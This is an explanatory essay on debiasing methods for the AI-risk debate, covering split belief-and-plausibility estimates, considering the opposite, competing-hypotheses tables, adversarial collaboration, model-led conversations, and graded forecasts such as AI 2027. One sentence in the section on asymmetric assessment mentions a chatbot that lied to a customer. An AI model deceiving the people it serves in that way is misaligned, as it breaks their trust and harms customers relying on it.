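Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) doubts that one probability can express this kind of uncertainty. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) starts with a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. You can be sure of only one star, so the support for rolling a star is 1/6. The two blank sides make the support against 2/6, and the other 3/6 is ignorance. You might reasonably state a probability of 1/3, since a third of the sides you have seen have a star, but that number would not show that you had never seen half of the die.

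Lohn proposes that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The two answers need not add up to 100%. He calls the support for the event *Belief*, and 100% minus the support against it *Plausibility*. For the star, these are 1/6 and 4/6.

Lohn applies this to the starting forecasts of the sceptical and concerned groups in the eight-week forecasting project. Nobody asked the forecasters his two questions, but he shows that they could have given the same answer to one of them:

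| | Support for catastrophe | Support against | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Concerned group | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |

Lohn calculates the probability by dividing the support for catastrophe by the total support on both sides. In this hypothetical case, the two groups agree that there is hardly any evidence for catastrophe, and their 250-fold disagreement is about how good the evidence against it is. He doesn't claim that the groups actually thought this, and considers it more likely that the concerned group would have reported more support for catastrophe. But the concerned group's 25% could mean either that they knew a lot and saw a one in four chance, or that they knew almost nothing, and a policymaker would want to know which.

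With this method, people can express numerically that their evidence does not discriminate, by giving low figures in answer to both questions. The method also shows that small changes in the answers can greatly change some probabilities. If the concerned group in the table raised its support against catastrophe from 0.15% to 0.45%, its probability would fall from 25% to 10%. The result also depends on the rule chosen to convert the answers to a probability. Another common rule, which splits the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, would turn the same answers into about 25% for the sceptics and 50% for the concerned group.

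Combining experts' estimates raises the same difficulty. In one of Lohn's examples, one expert reports 15% support for a catastrophe and another independently reports 20%. Their combined support is 32% if the remainder of each expert's 100% represents ignorance, but one standard rule gives 4% if it represents evidence against a catastrophe. Lohn acknowledges that the available rules can give strange and conflicting results, and that his questions, like requests for a probability, require experts to put numbers on something they can't know.

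Answering his questions also requires the judgements that asymmetric assessment affects. A sceptic who finds the arguments for danger weak will report little evidence for danger and plenty against it, and a concerned person will do the opposite. Each may also count every observation that fits their view as evidence for it. It would help to ask people to include only observations they would have thought less likely if the other side were right, which would exclude the chatbot that lied to a customer from both sides' evidence.

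## Which methods help people judge both sides' arguments by one standard?

Asking people to be fair does little to stop them from judging the two sides' arguments by different standards. Students in Edwards and Smith's study and in Taber and Lodge's were told to be fair, but still favoured arguments for their own side. More specific procedures may work better, particularly if they make people choose a standard before they know which side it will help.

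### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, asked some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and asked others to check, as they rated a study, whether they would have given it the same rating if it had found the opposite.

Lord and colleagues ran two experiments with 150 people, one on new evidence about capital punishment and the other on how people test their first impression of someone's personality. In both, considering the opposite reduced bias more than trying to be fair did. Research on the bias blind spot suggests that people who are asked to be fair may believe they already are. Asking how they would judge the opposite result gives them something specific to check.

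Two findings that the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) mentions together would be good practice for judging evidence by one standard. METR ran a randomised trial with open-source programmers and found that they took longer over tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. Anthropic surveyed its own technical staff, whose median estimate was that AI doubled their coding speed. A sceptic who likes the trial can ask whether they would have thought it large enough if it had found that the tools helped. Someone concerned about AI who cites the survey can ask whether they would have trusted the staff's impressions if most had reported no benefit.

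A person can honestly answer "no" without being biased, because an improbable result can be a good reason to doubt a method, as with the bathroom scale that reads 20 kilograms. The question is therefore most useful for features that don't depend on the result, such as the number of participants or the choice of comparison group.

It is also unclear why the technique works. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review of such methods, describes two possibilities. People who think of an opposite outcome may split the difference, or they may feel less certain and choose a middle answer. Either habit would move their judgements towards the middle even when the middle is wrong, so a biologist who moved towards the middle on creationism would become less accurate.

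Considering the opposite can also have only a small effect. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, participants rated a supplier after seeing a high score that could raise their own ratings. This method lowered their average cost rating from 6.21 to 5.75, and their stated likelihood of using the supplier again from 73.5% to 68.2%. Both differences were about a third of a standard deviation and statistically borderline. The service rating hardly changed.

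A more demanding version has people write at least three arguments for the opposite hypothesis. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* describes both this procedure and one in which the researchers supply the three arguments. The second may suit the AI debate better, because someone who has read little of the other side's work will probably write poor arguments for that side and may then conclude that it has no good ones.

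### A table of rival explanations

Considering the opposite deals with one piece of evidence at a time. Many intelligence agencies teach analysts to set out all the evidence together using the *analysis of competing hypotheses*, a procedure Richards Heuer developed at the CIA.

1. List every plausible explanation, including those you doubt.
2. List the evidence.
3. Make a table and mark whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation.
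4. Set aside evidence that is consistent with all of them.
5. Prefer the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence for it.

A simple version for the AI debate might look like this:

| Observation | *AI 2027* | *AI as Normal Technology* | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches very high benchmark scores | Consistent | Consistent | Set aside |
| Firms adopt AI gradually | Consistent | Consistent | Set aside |
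| Automated research makes AI progress several times faster | Consistent | Inconsistent | Keep |

The table makes people consider how well the evidence fits the rival view, which they usually overlook. But "consistent" is a crude label. Suppose an observation has a probability of 0.9 on one view and 0.4 on the other. An analyst could call it consistent with both and set it aside, although it favors the first view with a likelihood ratio of 2.25. Setting aside ten independent observations like this would mean ignoring evidence with a combined ratio of more than 3,000.

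Each side should also fill in its own column, since people can misjudge what their opponents expected.

Agencies adopted the technique with little testing. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* explains that agencies accepted such methods because the methods looked sensible and seemed better than nothing. One of its two studies suggests that people may do better when the table has explanations in rows and evidence in columns, the reverse of the usual layout. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* argues that it is probably wrong to assume a structured technique is better than nothing.

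A trial published in 2018 by David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami supports that doubt. Analysts who had just learned the technique were better than untrained colleagues at telling which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate. The researchers cut the average error by 61% with a statistical correction, adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts.

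Teaching people to do the arithmetic may also help. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) gave 43 analysts comparable sets of probability problems before and after briefly teaching them how to organise the information. After the instruction, their answers were more consistent with one another and with Bayes' rule. Everyone received the instruction, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The problems also supplied the figures, whereas people in the AI debate have to estimate how probable an observation is on each view, and those estimates can be biased.

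### Stating and arguing the other side's case

Another method is to restate an opponent's argument, revise the restatement until the opponent agrees it is accurate, and only then criticise it. The opponent decides when you have understood the argument, so you can't end up refuting a version that nobody holds.

It might have helped if Alexander had asked Narayanan and Kapoor whether he understood their prediction about forecasting before he criticised it. They could have corrected his reading, and any disagreement that remained would have been about what they had said.

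Restating an opponent's argument fixes misunderstandings, but misunderstandings are only one reason people judge the two sides' arguments by different standards. In the eight-week forecasting project, pairs summarised each other's views and most people's forecasts still hardly changed, although opponents did not have to approve the final summaries.

One method is to switch sides and make the other side's case as well as you can. You then have to work on arguments you would normally neglect, and a few hours on those may teach you more than the same time spent polishing your own.

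Arguing a case can also persuade the person who argues it. The economists Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele tested this at international debating competitions, which assign speakers to sides at random. Debaters' factual beliefs shifted towards the side they had drawn, and they became more confident in its position. The effect persisted after an hour of exchanging arguments with the other side, and also when the reward for accurate answers was ten times larger.

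Because the debaters' sides were drawn at random, their original opinions can't explain the difference. Someone who has spent years defending one view of AI may have persuaded themselves in the same way, so they have good reason to spend some time arguing the other side. But switching once may just replace one bias with another. Arguing both sides in turn, with about equal time and effort on each, seems safer, although the debating experiment did not test that.

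### Agreeing on the test beforehand

To consider the opposite, one person imagines a different result. In an adversarial collaboration, both sides have to approve the method before seeing any results, so neither can easily object to the method later just because the results favoured the other side.

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked scholars what such collaboration was like. They contacted 87 people from 18 projects, and 29 people from 13 projects replied, including three neutral arbiters. When asked whether they or their adversaries had changed their beliefs, about 34% reported some change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave an answer that the researchers classed as "complicated".

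Some of the complicated answers described real progress. One scholar said the studies had shown when their own intuition held and when their collaborator's did. Another, who reported a change of mind, had learned that one of their team's choices in analysing data had partly caused a dramatic conflict with the existing theory. A third, who reported no change, said that people don't seem to change their minds much and "just open them a little wider".

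Every scholar surveyed who thought the results favoured one side thought it was their own side, and five complained that their adversary had not changed enough. So people may still judge the two sides by different standards even when both have agreed on the test. But scholars whose theories did badly may have been less willing to answer the survey, and an arbiter of several projects said the results usually showed that both sides had been exaggerating.

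Everyone who replied came from a project that had finished or was close to finishing, so the survey can't show how often such projects collapse. It also relied on people's memories of their beliefs. Tetlock and Clark had promoted the method and taken part in such projects, including the one on political rigidity. Still, most participants found the work harder than an ordinary project. Twenty-seven of the 29 would do it again, but nine of those would agree only in the right circumstances.

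One arbiter hid from herself which experimental condition was which until she had analysed the data and written up the results. Other arbiters separated adversaries into different email threads when a discussion became heated. Participants recommended writing down in advance what each person believed and what they would believe after each possible result. Recording the predicted beliefs is especially valuable because it would expose anyone who treated two opposite findings as support for the same view.

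Language models can do some of the preparation for an adversarial collaboration. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a dispute about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a picture. The two camps disagreed about whether the error would be greater when the minority in the picture was also a minority where the participant lived.

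Models extracted each camp's claims from its writing, organised them and proposed experiments. The researchers then refined the designs and ran two experiments that varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and of the participants' communities. The overestimate was greater when these ethnicities matched, and the camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged after they saw the results.

Mellers and colleagues did not compare their AI-assisted collaboration with one that had no AI, so the model's help may have made little difference. The camps also disagreed about a question that two experiments could answer. In the AI debate, a model could sort claims in the same way, but it could not propose a test of extinction by 2100 that would give a result next year. The adversarial collaboration on AI risk had trouble finding even one question whose answer would bring the two sides much closer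 by 2030.

### Conversations with a language model

People can also argue with a model directly. In a 2024 experiment published in *Science*, conversations with a model substantially reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and the reduction lasted. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested whether the conversations worked because people trusted an AI more than a human.

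Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, or another belief that most experts would reject, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then exchanged two rounds of messages with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue against the belief with facts and evidence, and rated their confidence again. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an expert.

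Confidence fell by 10 points, from roughly 85 to 75, among the 506 people who had named a conspiracy theory, and by 5 points among the 449 with another unsupported belief. It made no detectable difference whether people thought they were talking to an AI or an expert, which fits Mercier and Sperber's test with trusted and distrusted sources.

If these ratings were probabilities, a fall from 85% to 75% would mean that people treated the conversation as evidence about twice as likely to arise if their belief was false as if it was true. People evidently respond to arguments against beliefs they hold firmly. But Boissin and colleagues had no comparison group that talked about something else, so ratings may have fallen partly because participants wanted to give the expected answer.

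Disputes without an agreed answer are harder. The researchers in this experiment knew which way people's beliefs ought to move because they kept only beliefs that conflicted with expert consensus, excluding 221 people whose beliefs did not. Many beliefs about when powerful AI will arrive would have been excluded too, because the experts disagree.

To show that talking to a model helps people judge arguments, researchers would need to find that people became better at telling good arguments from bad ones. Closer agreement between the two sides wouldn't be enough. Suppose a model talked to people on both sides of the AI debate and made each person 10 points less confident in their own view. The two sides would move closer together, but whichever side was right would become less accurate.

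It is also hard for a language model to judge this dispute neutrally, because the companies that build these models have an interest in what people believe about AI, and a model's instructions determine which side it argues for. People could instead ask a model for the best case on each side and check the facts it gives, without asking it who is right.

### Committing to forecasts

Predictions are harder to reinterpret when people write them down with a number and a date. In a survey by the AI Digest, 421 people forecast what would happen in AI during 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The table gives the main results.

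| Question | When people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing problems in software (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
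| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The starting values were partly out of date. For instance, OpenAI's o3 model had raised the FrontierMath score to about 24% by OpenAI's own measurements, and the revenue figure used an OpenAI number from August 2024. Even so, the median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly good, while those for revenue and public concern were far off. People could also give a range that they were 80% sure contained the answer, but only 58% of the ranges for revenue contained it.

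Most of the forecasters were on the concerned side. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. They were surprised by AI companies' high earnings and the public's lack of worry.

Forecasters with short timelines did not score clearly better or worse than those with long ones. Those who expected such machines by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, and those who expected them later averaged 0.059, where higher is better. If the two groups were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 39% of the time. Epoch AI points out that someone may have long timelines because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to progress, and so may expect the same benchmark results as someone with short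 timelines. The joint statement by the *AI 2027* writers and Narayanan and Kapoor shows the same kind of agreement between people with different timelines.

The revenue question might have been more informative, since people who expect AI to be slow to become useful should have been more surprised by $30.4 billion. But too few of them took part in the survey to compare the two sides.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, also graded its own scenario. In February 2026 it calculated that progress on its quantitative predictions was about 65% as fast as forecast. It had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best result was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion, but the company reached a $500 billion valuation four months later than predicted. The race between the leading American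 companies was closer than the scenario had described.

The writers deserve credit for making predictions that could be proved wrong, and for choosing a headline figure that made them look worse. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%. They averaged by category instead because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. One result was ambiguous because the length of coding task that AI could complete was growing at 1.04 times the rate in a central version of their model, but only 0.66 times the rate on their published graph, which contained an error.

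In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) repeated the exercise in August and got 70% to 90%. They had dropped some older predictions, including the one about benchmarks in mid-2025, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean progress had sped up. The update names public attention to AI as the biggest error. The scenario had also described the Chinese government combining the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which had not happened.

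These grades include no comparison with a rival forecast. A scenario whose events unfold at 75% of the predicted speed has done well if everyone else expected 30%, but badly if a simple extrapolation would have come closer. To tell which side the record favours, someone would have to grade an equally detailed sceptical scenario from the same date.

### A surprise in November 2026

The *AI 2027* team has changed its forecasts in both directions. During 2025, the team moved its dates later. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved them earlier, and Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the team changed its forecasts little and felt somewhat more confident in them.

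By November, METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speedup. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. The chance of that had been less than 4% even in their most aggressive model from August. They all now expect that, unless people deliberately slow development, 2027 will probably bring AI systems so good at research that a company would rather rely on them alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

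This is more directly relevant to the dispute than benchmark scores, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect automated research to run into other limits. It is also newer than the data in which Naam saw no acceleration. But METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At the low end, AI would have contributed a factor of only about 1.2, which many sceptics could accept.

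The speed-up surprised the writers, which counts against their August model, but it may still be evidence for their side. Suppose their model gave the speed-up a 4% chance and a sceptical model would have given it 1%. The likelihood ratio is then 4, which should raise a person's confidence in the writers' side from 50% to 80%. If the sceptical model would have given it 3%, that confidence should rise only to 57%. Without a sceptical estimate from before November, each side can now choose the figure that favours it.

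In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks many people who changed their timelines after METR's report should have done so earlier. He asks why they needed METR to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own progress. One fair answer is that the companies have a stake in what they claim, so an independent report should count for more. People who had written down in the spring what they would believe if the companies' claims proved true could now check whether they had followed their own rule. Mowshowitz still puts the chance of automated AI researchers in 2027 below 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting.

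### When more argument isn't worth the time

All of these methods take time, and some people think that time is better spent elsewhere. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute once hoped that two people could settle a disagreement about AI alignment by talking for long enough. Over several years, the researcher spent about 200 hours trying this with five people who held very different views, perhaps half of that time with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. They tried informal argument, discussions with a facilitator, and written and live debates, but none noticeably sped up agreement.

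The researcher concluded that another hour was unlikely to help, because established thinkers already agree about most things that are easy to test. Their remaining differences are in worldview and reappear at every level of detail. The researcher still recommends writing arguments down and sometimes debating opponents. Even if the opponent never changes sides, a good argument can persuade onlookers, and a debate can expose a weak point in one's own case.

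One reader replied that 200 hours is not much for a question this important. A colleague answered that others at the institute had also spent many hours on it, and that a thousand more with one person would take much of a year away from research. Another reader asked how many of the hours were spent on a structured search for cruxes, and whether people could take breaks of several days so that they could change their minds without seeming to lose. Others said the published dialogues had helped newcomers understand why people disagree.

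Leaving old disagreements alone may also do harm. One reader wrote that outsiders have some reason to ignore a field that has disagreed about basic matters for years and whose theories have produced few distinctive predictions. This could add to asymmetric assessment, since machine-learning researchers who stay away for that reason won't hear the best arguments for concern.

The most practical reply was that opponents should stop trying to persuade each other and publish a list of experiments whose results would change their minds. They could then leave the dispute until someone had run them. Christiano's response to METR's report gives this some support. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano made new predictions of very rapid progress and called for a pause. That doesn't mean he now agrees with the researcher about alignment, but it suggests that a measurement can change someone's mind where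 years of conversation might not.
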